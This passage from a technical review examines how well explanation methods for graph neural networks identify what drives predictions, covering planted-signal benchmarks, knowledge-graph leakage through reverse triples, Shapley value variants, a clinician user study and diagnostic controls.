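Both explainers may be describing the GESN perfectly, even though someone who knew only the planted rule would conclude that they work poorly on it. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the GESN used the degrees and the other two networks used the shapes, but on this dataset both explainers fit the degree rule better for GC.

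The argument is also somewhat circular, because it uses explainers to find out what a model relies on, and the benchmark is meant to test explainers. On BA2grid, where one class has a planted grid, Integrated Gradients fits the degree rule better for the GIN (1.00 against 0.86), while CAM fits the planted rule better (0.95 against 0.82). Fontanesi and colleagues suspect that gradients are biased towards high-degree nodes whenever the features are uninformative, as in these datasets.

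Editing the graphs would be a more independent check. Adding an edge far from the shape changes the average degree but not the shape, so if the prediction flips, it must depend on something other than the shape. The counterfactual edits that Villia and colleagues found on such graphs are a hint that this happens, since many of them touched no node of the shape, as expected if the model counts edges.

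A fair benchmark therefore needs a single reason for each label and a model so accurate that it must be using that reason. For comparison, it also needs the scores of a random ranking and of a method that ignores the model. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* contains three tasks: infection, community and saturation. An infection task, like the one He and colleagues used, can come close to meeting these conditions. If only one shortest path connects a node to an infected one, a model that reliably gives the right distance almost has to use that path.

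Even on a fair benchmark, an explainer's success depends on the size of the planted subgraph it has to recover. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* reports that eight leading explainers failed when this subgraph was large. Similarly, Borile and colleagues found that in link prediction, GNNExplainer's small masks missed most of a large group of relevant edges.

### Family relations in knowledge graphs

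Family relations in a knowledge graph can provide known reasons without anyone having to plant them. If Maria is married to Paul and Paul has a child, Tom, those two triples are a good reason to predict that Tom is also Maria's child. *LinkLogic* (2024) builds a benchmark of this kind from FB13, a part of Freebase with 13 relations, including parent, child and spouse. It compares its method's ranking of paths with that of a simple baseline, which sorts the same paths by a path score.

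Redundancy is hard to avoid here as well. The graph may also state that Maria is Tom's parent, which is the predicted fact in reverse. *LinkLogic* assigns 80% of the triples to training at random, so when the graph records both directions, the reverse triple will usually be in the training data. An embedding model could use that triple and ignore the marriage, so a benchmark has to accept every valid reason.

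### Four kinds of planted signal

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted signals that resemble processes in a cell, in small graphs where each node has one number as its feature, like the activity of a gene:

- In the "needle" design, one node out of eight determines the class.
- In the "hub" design, a central node changes moderately with the class and its neighbours change more. The graph has ten nodes.
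- In the "pathway" design, the average over five connected nodes out of 12 determines the class.
- In the "cascade" design, five nodes out of 12 form a chain along which the signal grows stronger in one class, with the opposite pattern in the other.

They generated 300 graphs per design, trained a three-layer network on each set, and tested four explainers on 20 held-out graphs. Saliency, the simplest, uses the size of the gradient for each node's feature. The table gives the average share of the total score that fell on the planted nodes:

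| Design | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Higgins and colleagues call saliency the best method for finding a single driver because it ranked the right node first in all 20 needle graphs. GNNExplainer did so in 18, and Integrated Gradients and LRP in 14 each. But saliency spread most of its total score over the seven irrelevant nodes. It is therefore the better choice for someone who will follow up only the top node, but its scores are a poor measure of how much that node matters compared with the rest.

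Integrated Gradients and LRP clearly do best on the pathway and the cascade, while Saliency and GNNExplainer are barely above the 0.42 that equal scores would give. LRP's result is surprising because it was mostly no better than random in the link tests by Borile and colleagues, so its quality seems to depend heavily on the task and the model.

All four networks classified their test graphs perfectly, and Higgins and colleagues infer that any differences come from the explainers. In the hub design, however, the neighbours have values near +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with noise of only 0.3, so any one of them is enough to identify the class. A network could rely on some neighbours more than others while still classifying every test graph correctly, and a faithful explainer would then give the rest a low score.

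The study also has an example of the weak-model pitfall. In a separate comparison of LRP rules, the needle network was only 80% accurate. The LRP rule that had found the right node in 70% of graphs now found it in 27%, and the share fell from 0.65 to 0.16. The network may not have properly learned which node to use, which is at least as likely as LRP having become worse at explaining.

None of the four methods removes nodes one at a time, so the study doesn't tell us how removal would do on these signals.

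### The same explainers on breast cancer data

Higgins and colleagues then trained a neural network to tell tumours from normal tissue, using gene activity in 1,109 tumour samples and 113 normal ones. The graph consisted of the 100,000 best-supported edges in a protein interaction network. The balanced accuracy on validation data was 89.7%.

Nobody knows the model's reasons here, so they used four well-known cancer genes (*TP53*, *BRCA1*, *ESR1* and *MYC*) as a stand-in. They asked whether each explainer gave high scores to a gene and its direct partners, a neighbourhood of 775 to 2,056 proteins. Enrichment is the average score inside the neighbourhood divided by the average outside. The ranges cover the four genes:

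| Method | Enrichment | AUC | Neighbourhood proteins in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4.4–11.2 | 0.26–0.29 | 10–24 |
| Saliency | 2.0–2.8 | 0.56–0.60 | 6–12 |
| LRP | 0.6–2.9 | 0.37–0.39 | 1–9 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1–0.3 | 0.35–0.36 | 3–9 |

A random order would put two to five neighbourhood proteins in the top 50 on average. Integrated Gradients has the highest count and the highest enrichment, but its AUC is far below the 0.5 of a random order. This can happen when a few proteins have very high scores. If four partners score 100, 0, 0 and 0 and all other proteins score 5, the enrichment is 5 but the AUC is 0.25. The top of such a list may be useful, but the order further down carries little information about these neighbourhoods.

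With Integrated Gradients, scores were highest among a gene's direct partners and fell with distance, while the four genes themselves scored exactly zero. Higgins and colleagues call this an "eye-of-the-storm" profile and see it as a signature of disease hubs, though I think a more mundane explanation is possible.

Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any node whose feature equals the baseline, so the inputs for these genes may have been zero or missing. Saliency, which doesn't depend on the size of the input in this way, gave *ESR1* and *TP53* high scores.

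They turned the profile into a hub score, which divides the average score one and two steps from a protein by the average further away, and combined the rankings of several explainers. Among about 11,000 proteins, *TP53* rose from rank 79 with Integrated Gradients alone to rank 5, and *BRCA1* from 900 to 72 with tuned weights. *ESR1* fell from 20 to 70 and *MYC* from 27 to 54. But they designed the score from a pattern around these four genes, so the genes' ranks are a weak test of it. A fair test would use cancer genes that weren't used to design the score.

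Well-connected proteins may also rank high whatever the disease. Higgins and colleagues report that combining explainers made scores less dependent on the number of connections, which explained 2% of the variance in the combined score, compared with 20% for Integrated Gradients. But the rank correlation with the number of connections, which matters more for a ranking, rose from 0.72 to 0.79 with tuned weights. They call for controls matched by number of connections and treat the top proteins as hypotheses.

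### Do explanations help experts decide?

Only a study with people can measure whether an explanation is also useful to its reader. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports a small one. Its model, TxGNN, predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. TxGNN has a message-passing encoder and a DistMult decoder, and its knowledge graph covers 17,080 diseases and 7,957 drugs. The explanations are paths from the disease to the drug through genes, proteins and other diseases, chosen with GraphMask, which replaces messages with a learned baseline.

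The paths first passed a fidelity test. The model predicted almost as well with only the 15% of edges that GraphMask scored above 0.5 as it did with the whole graph (an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.886, compared with 0.890). The area fell to 0.628 when the model used only the other 85%.

The user study had 12 participants: five physicians, five clinical researchers, and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each judged 16 predictions, 12 of them correct, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. They saw the paths for some predictions and only the model's confidence score for others. Huang and colleagues randomized and balanced the order and the conditions.

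| | Without paths | With paths | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 54% | 79% | 0.044 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.004 |
| Time per prediction | 18 s | 58 s | 0.001 |

The evidence for a gain in confidence is stronger than for a gain in accuracy. Huang and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes. A standard correction for these three outcomes would require a p-value below 0.017, and the accuracy result would not meet that threshold.

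The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. Since 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, a participant who always agreed with the model would have scored 75%. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the paths helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones or just made them more willing to agree. Results for the four wrong predictions would be more informative, although four is very few. Similarly, the significant rise in confidence for correct predictions is good only if confidence rose less for wrong ones.

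Participants who saw paths also spent three times as long on each prediction as those who didn't, and the extra thought may have helped by itself. The study had no control group that saw plausible paths from a random ranking, so it doesn't show how much the choice of path matters or whether a more faithful ranking would help people more.

In the questionnaire, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. Like the PaGE-Link survey, the questionnaire measures what people find convincing. Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot and acknowledge that it is small.

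Huang and colleagues also compared the paths for three rare diseases with the medical literature. For Kleefstra syndrome, which delays speech and development, TxGNN ranked zolpidem first. The path ran through a gene for a receptor that the drug acts on. Zolpidem is a sleeping pill, but there are reports of it temporarily activating underactive parts of the brain. The example is intriguing, but they looked for support after seeing the path, and a large medical literature can support many paths.

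*Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* presents another path method, XAIPath, and describes its explanations as clearer and easier to interpret. In a manual check of the top ten drugs for each of 15 diseases, 31% of the drug-disease pairs had a known association and 51% had none in the literature. This check evaluated only the model's predictions. Finding out whether the paths help readers pick out the promising drugs among the 51% would take a trial with people and, eventually, tests of the drugs.

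## When is a ranking right about the model but wrong about the world?

A path from TxGNN can correctly show what the model used and still lead a pharmacologist to study the wrong protein, because a model may depend on gaps, duplicates or record-keeping habits in the data that have nothing to do with drugs and diseases.

### Two ways to share credit

The distinction between "true to the model" and "true to the data" comes from a dispute about Shapley values. Computing a Shapley value requires the model's output when only some of the features are known, so the program has to fill in the others. Chen and colleagues compare two ways to fill them in. The interventional method draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, while the observational method draws values that usually occur with the known ones.

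Suppose two features always have the same value, and the model outputs the first feature. Both are 1 for the input being explained, and each averages 0 over the data. The interventional values are 1 and 0, because the model never reads the second feature. The observational values are 0.5 each, because knowing either feature is enough to predict the output.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. A nonzero observational value can be useful to someone who suspects that a model relies indirectly on a feature its designers deliberately left out, such as ethnicity.

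Two further experiments show when each method helps. The first ranked the features of loan applicants and set each applicant's top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This had to happen because the interventional value of a feature in a linear model is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. The value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight, $x_i$ its value and $\mu_i$ its average.

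The second, more informative experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A Lasso model, which tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group, predicted the response. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. Switching to an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, also improved the interventional ranking, and took seconds, compared with six hours for the observational calculation. So an analyst can bring a ranking that is true to the model closer to the data by choosing a different model.

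Neither the interventional nor the observational method identifies causes in the world. "Interventional" refers to changing the model's input, not a real patient or gene. Observational values reflect correlations, which different causal relationships can produce. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) considers three cases with two correlated features: one causes the other, a third factor causes both, or they affect each other. The observational values, averaged over both orders of the features, are the same in all three cases.

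On a graph, fixed-model removal resembles the interventional method because it deletes one edge and keeps all the others, even those that rarely occur without it. An observational ranking would need a model of which edges occur together. With leave-one-out retraining, the new model can use correlated facts in place of the deleted one, but the resulting ranking still describes what a particular kind of model would learn.

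### Evidence that the model cannot use

People with many friends in common often become friends, and counting common neighbours is one of the oldest ways to predict links. *Can GNNs Learn Link Heuristics?* (Liang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard graph neural networks cannot effectively learn this count. They usually take a weighted average over a node's neighbours, and an average doesn't show how many values went into it. The decoder then combines the two nodes' vectors, which no longer contain the number of neighbours, so it can't recover how many the nodes share.

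A ring of eight nodes, numbered 1 to 8 in order, shows how this affects a ranking. Nodes 1 and 3 share a neighbour, node 2, while nodes 1 and 5 share none. The graph neural network has one layer, which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, followed by an inner-product decoder.

| | Averaging, all features equal to 1 | Adding, all features equal to 1 | Adding, a separate identity entry per node |
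|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 1–3 (one common neighbour) | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Score of 1–5 (no common neighbour) | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Drop in 1–3 without the edge to node 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Drop in 1–3 without the edge from 1 to 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the first two columns, the edge to the shared neighbour has the same effect as an edge that leads elsewhere. The ranking is right about these networks, but if the ring's edges represented friendships that form through shared friends, the ranking would be wrong about how those friendships form.

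The third column shows a limit to this claim. When every node has its own entry in the feature vector, adding up the neighbours' vectors gives a list of the neighbours, and the inner product of two such lists is the exact number of common neighbours. The argument by Liang and colleagues therefore applies only to networks that average or cannot tell nodes apart. *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs* (Shao, Käfer and colleagues, 2026) studies the second problem. Standard networks give identical vectors to nodes in the same structural position, so some candidate links necessarily get identical scores. On artificial graphs with many such links, the message-passing networks scored up to 15% below LINKX, a model without graph convolutions.

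Liang and colleagues tested their argument on four large benchmarks. They gave a GCN the nodes' features, a set of link heuristics such as the number of common neighbours, or both. In another version, each node had a vector of its own that the model adjusted during training. The scores are percentages, and each benchmark has its own measure:

| Graph | Average degree | Heuristics only | GCN with features | GCN with features and heuristics | GCN with trainable node vectors |
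|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions (Hits@20) | 500 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 25.8 | 95.5 |
| Protein associations (Hits@100) | 73 | 49.2 | 12.2 | 49.7 | 63.5 |
| Citations (MRR) | 21 | 81.9 | 80.6 | 88.6 | 81.5 |
| Co-authors (Hits@50) | 8 | 53.0 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 50.2 |

The heuristics alone beat the GCN with features on every graph, and adding them to that GCN always improved its scores. Common neighbours may not explain all of this, because the best settings for the citation and co-author graphs also included the shortest distance between the two nodes. On the two dense graphs, trainable node vectors worked far better than the heuristics, and adding the heuristics to them lowered the scores. Liang and colleagues explain that a trainable vector can store which other nodes its node links to. Such a vector works much like the identity entries in the ring.

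SEAL and related methods supply the missing information through labels. They extract the subgraph around a candidate link and label each node with its distances to the two ends, so a common neighbour gets the label (1, 1). Messages can carry these labels back to the two ends. Liang and colleagues doubt that this fully works, because averaging can blur the labels too. The distances 1, 2, 3 and 10 have the same average as 3, 3, 4, 4 and 6, although only the first list includes a common neighbour. But this example treats labels as plain numbers. If (1, 1) has its own vector entry, that entry averages 1/4 for the first list and 0 for the second.

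SEAL outperformed the GCN with features on all four graphs, scoring 48.8% against 12.2% on protein associations. Anyone who ranks drivers for such a model has to recompute the labels after each deletion, because otherwise a node keeps the label of a common neighbour after losing the edge that made it one.

### Answers that leak through reverse triples

A model can also reach the right answer from a record that would not exist in real use. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) explains that Freebase stored each new fact as a pair of reverse triples. If the test set contains (Maria, parent of, Tom), the training set may contain (Tom, child of, Maria). The training set contained the reverse of 70% of the test triples in FB15k, an older benchmark from Freebase, and 93% of those in WN18, an older benchmark of word meanings.

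Leave-one-out retraining would probably rank the reverse triple first among the drivers. That ranking would be right about the model, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about families. The prediction is also unnecessary, because a database that stores one direction already has the other. Hiding the target link during message passing keeps the model from seeing the target itself, but it doesn't remove the reverse triple, which is a separate fact.

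In 2015, Toutanova and Chen showed in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* that a simple model could score well by using such redundancy. Their model used only the relations that already connected two entities directly. It reached an MRR of 0.779 on FB15k, compared with 0.555 for their DistMult. They then built FB15k-237, where no test triple joins two entities that the training set already links. The embedding models did better than the simple one on that graph.

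Akrami and colleagues predicted links using only rules that reverse a relation. These rules put the right answer first for 71.6% of queries on FB15k and 96.4% on WN18, while the best embedding models scored 73.8% and 94.6%. The MRR of RotatE fell from 0.95 on WN18 to 0.476 on WN18RR, which leaves out the reverse triples. Removing these triples also changed the order of the models. ComplEx had a higher Hits@10 than the older TransE on FB15k (83.2% to 62.4%) but a lower one on FB15k-237 (42.3% to 47.5%).

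Other redundancies are harder to notice. In YAGO3-10, another benchmark, the relations "is affiliated to" and "plays for" largely duplicate each other and make up more than 63% of the test set. RotatE had an MRR of 0.612 on these two relations and 0.304 on the rest. FB15k also has relations that connect every subject to every object, such as the one between sports teams and their positions. Every team in a league has the same positions, so the drivers of a prediction about one team may well be facts about the others.

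All this may be an argument for ranking drivers. Galárraga argues that explanations could have revealed in advance that embedding models mainly captured reversed relations on these benchmarks. I find this convincing for reverse triples, since they would repeatedly rank first among the drivers, which is hard to misread. But the analyst has to examine more than one prediction to see the pattern, and then recognize it as a shortcut. Researchers found the leak by inspecting the data.

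To find patterns across many predictions, Pezeshkpour and colleagues collected the most influential facts that CRIAGE had selected for each relation in YAGO3-10. Some patterns were sensible, such as inferring a person's child from the person's spouse. But ConvE inferred that a place lies in a country from the fact that it lies in a neighbouring country, which the researchers call incorrect. DistMult inferred that a place in a country also lies in that country's capital, which is hardly better, though they don't criticize it. An accuracy score would not have revealed either pattern.

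### Popular nodes

Some entities are good guesses for almost any query. A drug with dozens of recorded uses is more likely than a new drug to be the answer to a random question about treatments, and a model can learn this without learning any biology. Toutanova and Chen included a baseline that scores entities only by how often each occurs as the subject or object of a relation, without checking whether two entities fit together. It still reached an MRR of 0.216 on FB15k, with 14,951 candidate entities.

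Suppose a model scores a drug by the logarithm of its number of recorded uses, whatever the disease. Removing facts one at a time is a poor way to detect this. If the drug has 40 recorded uses, deleting any one of them lowers the score by only 0.025, while deleting 39 lowers it by 3.7. The ranking is a long list of small, equal drivers, which an analyst could mistake for broad support for the prediction. Comparing the drug's drivers for asthma, malaria and gout would reveal the problem more clearly, because the list is the same for every disease.

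A ranking of nodes can favour hubs because they lie on many routes through the graph and can relay many messages, whatever the subject. The protein rankings by Higgins and colleagues, for example, tended to favour well-connected proteins. This doesn't prove that the rankings are wrong, since some proteins really are hubs. But scientists also record more interactions for the proteins they study most, and the graph alone can't show whether a protein has many links because it is a real hub or because it is well studied.

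*A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent relation between a node's number of neighbours and how well models predict its links. A measure of how much a node's surroundings overlap with those of its neighbours tracked performance better. The paper also found that a node's new neighbours tend to be less connected to its existing ones. Drivers that explain old links well may therefore be less useful for future links.

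### Edges that carry no information

A network may use edges even when they have nothing to do with the right answer. In *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023) created a task in which the label depends only on the sum of the node features and the edges are random. A network trained with the edges reached an accuracy of 94.5%, while the same network trained without them reached 97.5%. Setting the weights on neighbours' messages to zero would have removed the edges' influence on the first network, but training didn't lead to those weights.

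The reason lies in how gradient descent chooses between solutions that fit the data equally well. Take a network with one layer that multiplies each node's own feature by $w_1$ and each neighbour's feature by $w_2$, then adds everything up. If every node has $r$ neighbours, the output is

$$(w_1 + r\,w_2)\sum_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the feature of node $i$. With $r = 5$, the network gives the correct sum whenever $w_1 + 5w_2 = 1$. Ignoring the graph, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, is one solution. But gradient descent favours small weights, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is $w_1 = 1/26$ and $w_2 = 5/26$. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove the general rule for classification on such graphs, $w_2 = r\,w_1$. The more neighbours each node has, the more the network relies on them.

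For a graph of six nodes, each with a feature of 1 and connected to the five others, the model outputs 6. Deleting one edge lowers the output by 0.38, and deleting all of them lowers it to 0.23. The edges account for 96% of the output, so ranking them by their effect on it is entirely true to the model, but the correct sum is 6 with or without them. The predicted class depends on the sign of the output and stays the same even without any edges, so measuring the class as well as the score would give a first hint of this mismatch.

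The predicted class is less reliable on irregular graphs. A network trained on graphs with five neighbours per node classified other regular graphs perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 75.9% on star-shaped graphs, where a single node connects to all the others. The labels followed the same rule in all of these graphs.

Results on real data are mixed. This table compares GraphConv, a message-passing network, with a model that uses no edges. For the last column, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues added edges between nodes with few neighbours to make the degrees more equal, and marked the new edges so that the network could distinguish them from the original ones.

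| Dataset | No edges | Original edges | More equal degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzymes (accuracy) | 64.2 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| Proteins (accuracy) | 74.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| NCI1 (accuracy) | 72.8 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| mol-hiv (AUC) | 69.5 | 78.2 | 80.9 |

The original edges clearly did harm on Enzymes and clearly helped on NCI1 and mol-hiv. On Proteins, the first two values differ by less than their standard deviations, but the last column suggests that the edges hold information the network had failed to use. A network can therefore depend on edges that are useless, edges that help, or edges with useful information that it uses badly, and its ranking looks much the same in all three cases.

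### A record is not the thing it records

A ranking can only include facts that the graph contains. Toutanova and Chen give an example in which Barack Obama's nationality follows from two triples, which state that he was born in Honolulu and that Honolulu is a city of the United States. If the graph lacks the second triple, a model can still learn from other people's records that those born in Honolulu are usually American. The drivers would then include those people's nationalities in place of the missing fact that Honolulu is in the United States.

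The difference between the model and the world matters more when someone plans to act on the ranking. Suppose 40 of 100 drugs work, all because they bind to protein P. No database records P, but the graph does record binding to protein Q, which 36 of the 40 working drugs and 6 of the other 60 also bind. A model that predicts success from Q is right for 90 of the 100 drugs, and deleting a drug's edge to Q reverses the prediction for that drug. If a chemist altered one of the 36 drugs so that it no longer bound to Q but still bound to P, the drug would work as well as before.

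Deleting the record and altering the drug answer different questions:

$$f(\theta, G) - f(\theta, G \setminus e) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(e)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(\text{no } e)]$$

The left side is the effect of fixed-model removal, which is the change in the output $f$ when a program deletes the record $e$. The right side is the change in the average real outcome $Y$ when someone brings about or prevents the thing that $e$ records. The notation $do$ means that someone sets this by action, as in an experiment. The two sides can differ even in sign.

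Even in a complete graph, the effect of deleting a node in the model can differ from the effect of removing it in the world, because a real intervention has consequences that the deletion leaves out. When Li and colleagues delete a Twitter account from the graph, the remaining users keep their features and their connections to each other. If the account had never existed, some of its followers might never have met, and others might have followed a rival account. To estimate the real effect, an analyst needs an experiment or causal assumptions that the graph doesn't contain.

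### Finding wrong facts

A ranking can also be used in the opposite direction, starting from the predictions to find errors in the data. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reasoned that a wrong triple fits badly with its neighbours, so it should have the least influence on the model's prediction. They chose 100 triples, added one random false triple with the same object to the neighbourhood of each, and retrained DistMult. They then used CRIAGE to pick the neighbour with the least influence on the original triple.

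| Method | False triple has a random subject and relation | False triple has only a random subject |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Lowest model score | 16% | 26% |
| CRIAGE | 42% | 55% |

CRIAGE found the false triple more than twice as often as random choice. When two candidates were allowed, it found 62% and 76%. The paper is ambiguous about how the method chooses a candidate. It describes the choice as the triple with the least influence, but selects the lowest value of the change in score, which can be positive or negative. The lowest value could therefore belong to a triple that strongly opposes the target, and that is a different reason for suspicion than having no effect.

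The test also assumes that every neighbourhood contains exactly one error. If only 50 out of 1,000 neighbourhoods contained one, flagging one triple in each neighbourhood would catch about 28 errors, even if the 55% rate held, and would also flag about 970 correct facts. That is still better than random selection, which would catch about ten errors, and it may be worthwhile if checking a fact takes little effort.

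Deliberate errors are even harder to find. In another experiment, Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 correct predictions in YAGO3-10 that DistMult was least certain about, added one false triple for each, chosen to do the most damage, and retrained the model. Only 49.3% of the predictions still ranked first, compared with 87.6% after adding random false triples. Such a planted triple has high influence, so a search for the least influential facts would miss it. Someone worried about tampering should check the top of the ranking instead.

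### Controls

A few checks that take little compute can narrow down these cases, though no single check separates them all. One is to shuffle the labels, retrain the model and repeat the ranking. If the same nodes come first, their rank depends more on the graph than on what the model learned about the labels. The influence distributions of Xu and colleagues should fail this check, since they depend very little on what the network learned.

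Another test is to change the graph and keep everything else the same. The simplest version is to train without edges, which exposed the problem on Enzymes. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend always trying it. They also tried different kinds of random graphs in their artificial task while keeping the node features the same. Accuracy varied with the kind of graph, so the network must have used the edges. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) uses such comparisons to test datasets. It trains and tunes models on data with altered structure or features, and counts the structure as informative if models trained on altered structure do clearly worse than models trained on the original. The structure of COLLAB, a social network dataset, is informative by this test.

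A test for hubs should alter the graph without changing any node's degree. A program can do this by repeatedly picking two edges, $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$, and replacing them with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$. In a knowledge graph, it would swap the objects of triples with the same relation, so that each drug and each disease keeps its number of recorded treatments. If a model retrained on the altered graph still ranks the same drugs first, popularity is probably enough to explain their position. The same swaps would help with the benchmark on which Fontanesi and colleagues suspected a network of using degrees. They would break up the planted houses and cycles but leave the average degree unchanged, so a network that relies on the average degree should keep its accuracy.

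The last control is to compare the ranking with one from a second model that predicts about equally well. If the rankings differ, at least one of them reflects something about the model, since both models were trained on the same data. On YAGO3-10, DistMult and ConvE had MRRs of 0.458 and 0.497. Pezeshkpour and colleagues list four patterns of influential facts that the two models shared, four found only for DistMult, and four found only for ConvE. Borile and colleagues saw a similar split between two encoders on Cora. Rankings can also differ between seeds of the same model, so an analyst should compare several seeds before drawing conclusions from a difference between models.

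Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, since two models can learn the same shortcut. Making the second model as simple as possible helps. The reversal rules of Akrami and colleagues can represent only reversed relations, yet they match the best embedding models on FB15k and WN18. High accuracy on those benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a model has learned more than reversed relations.
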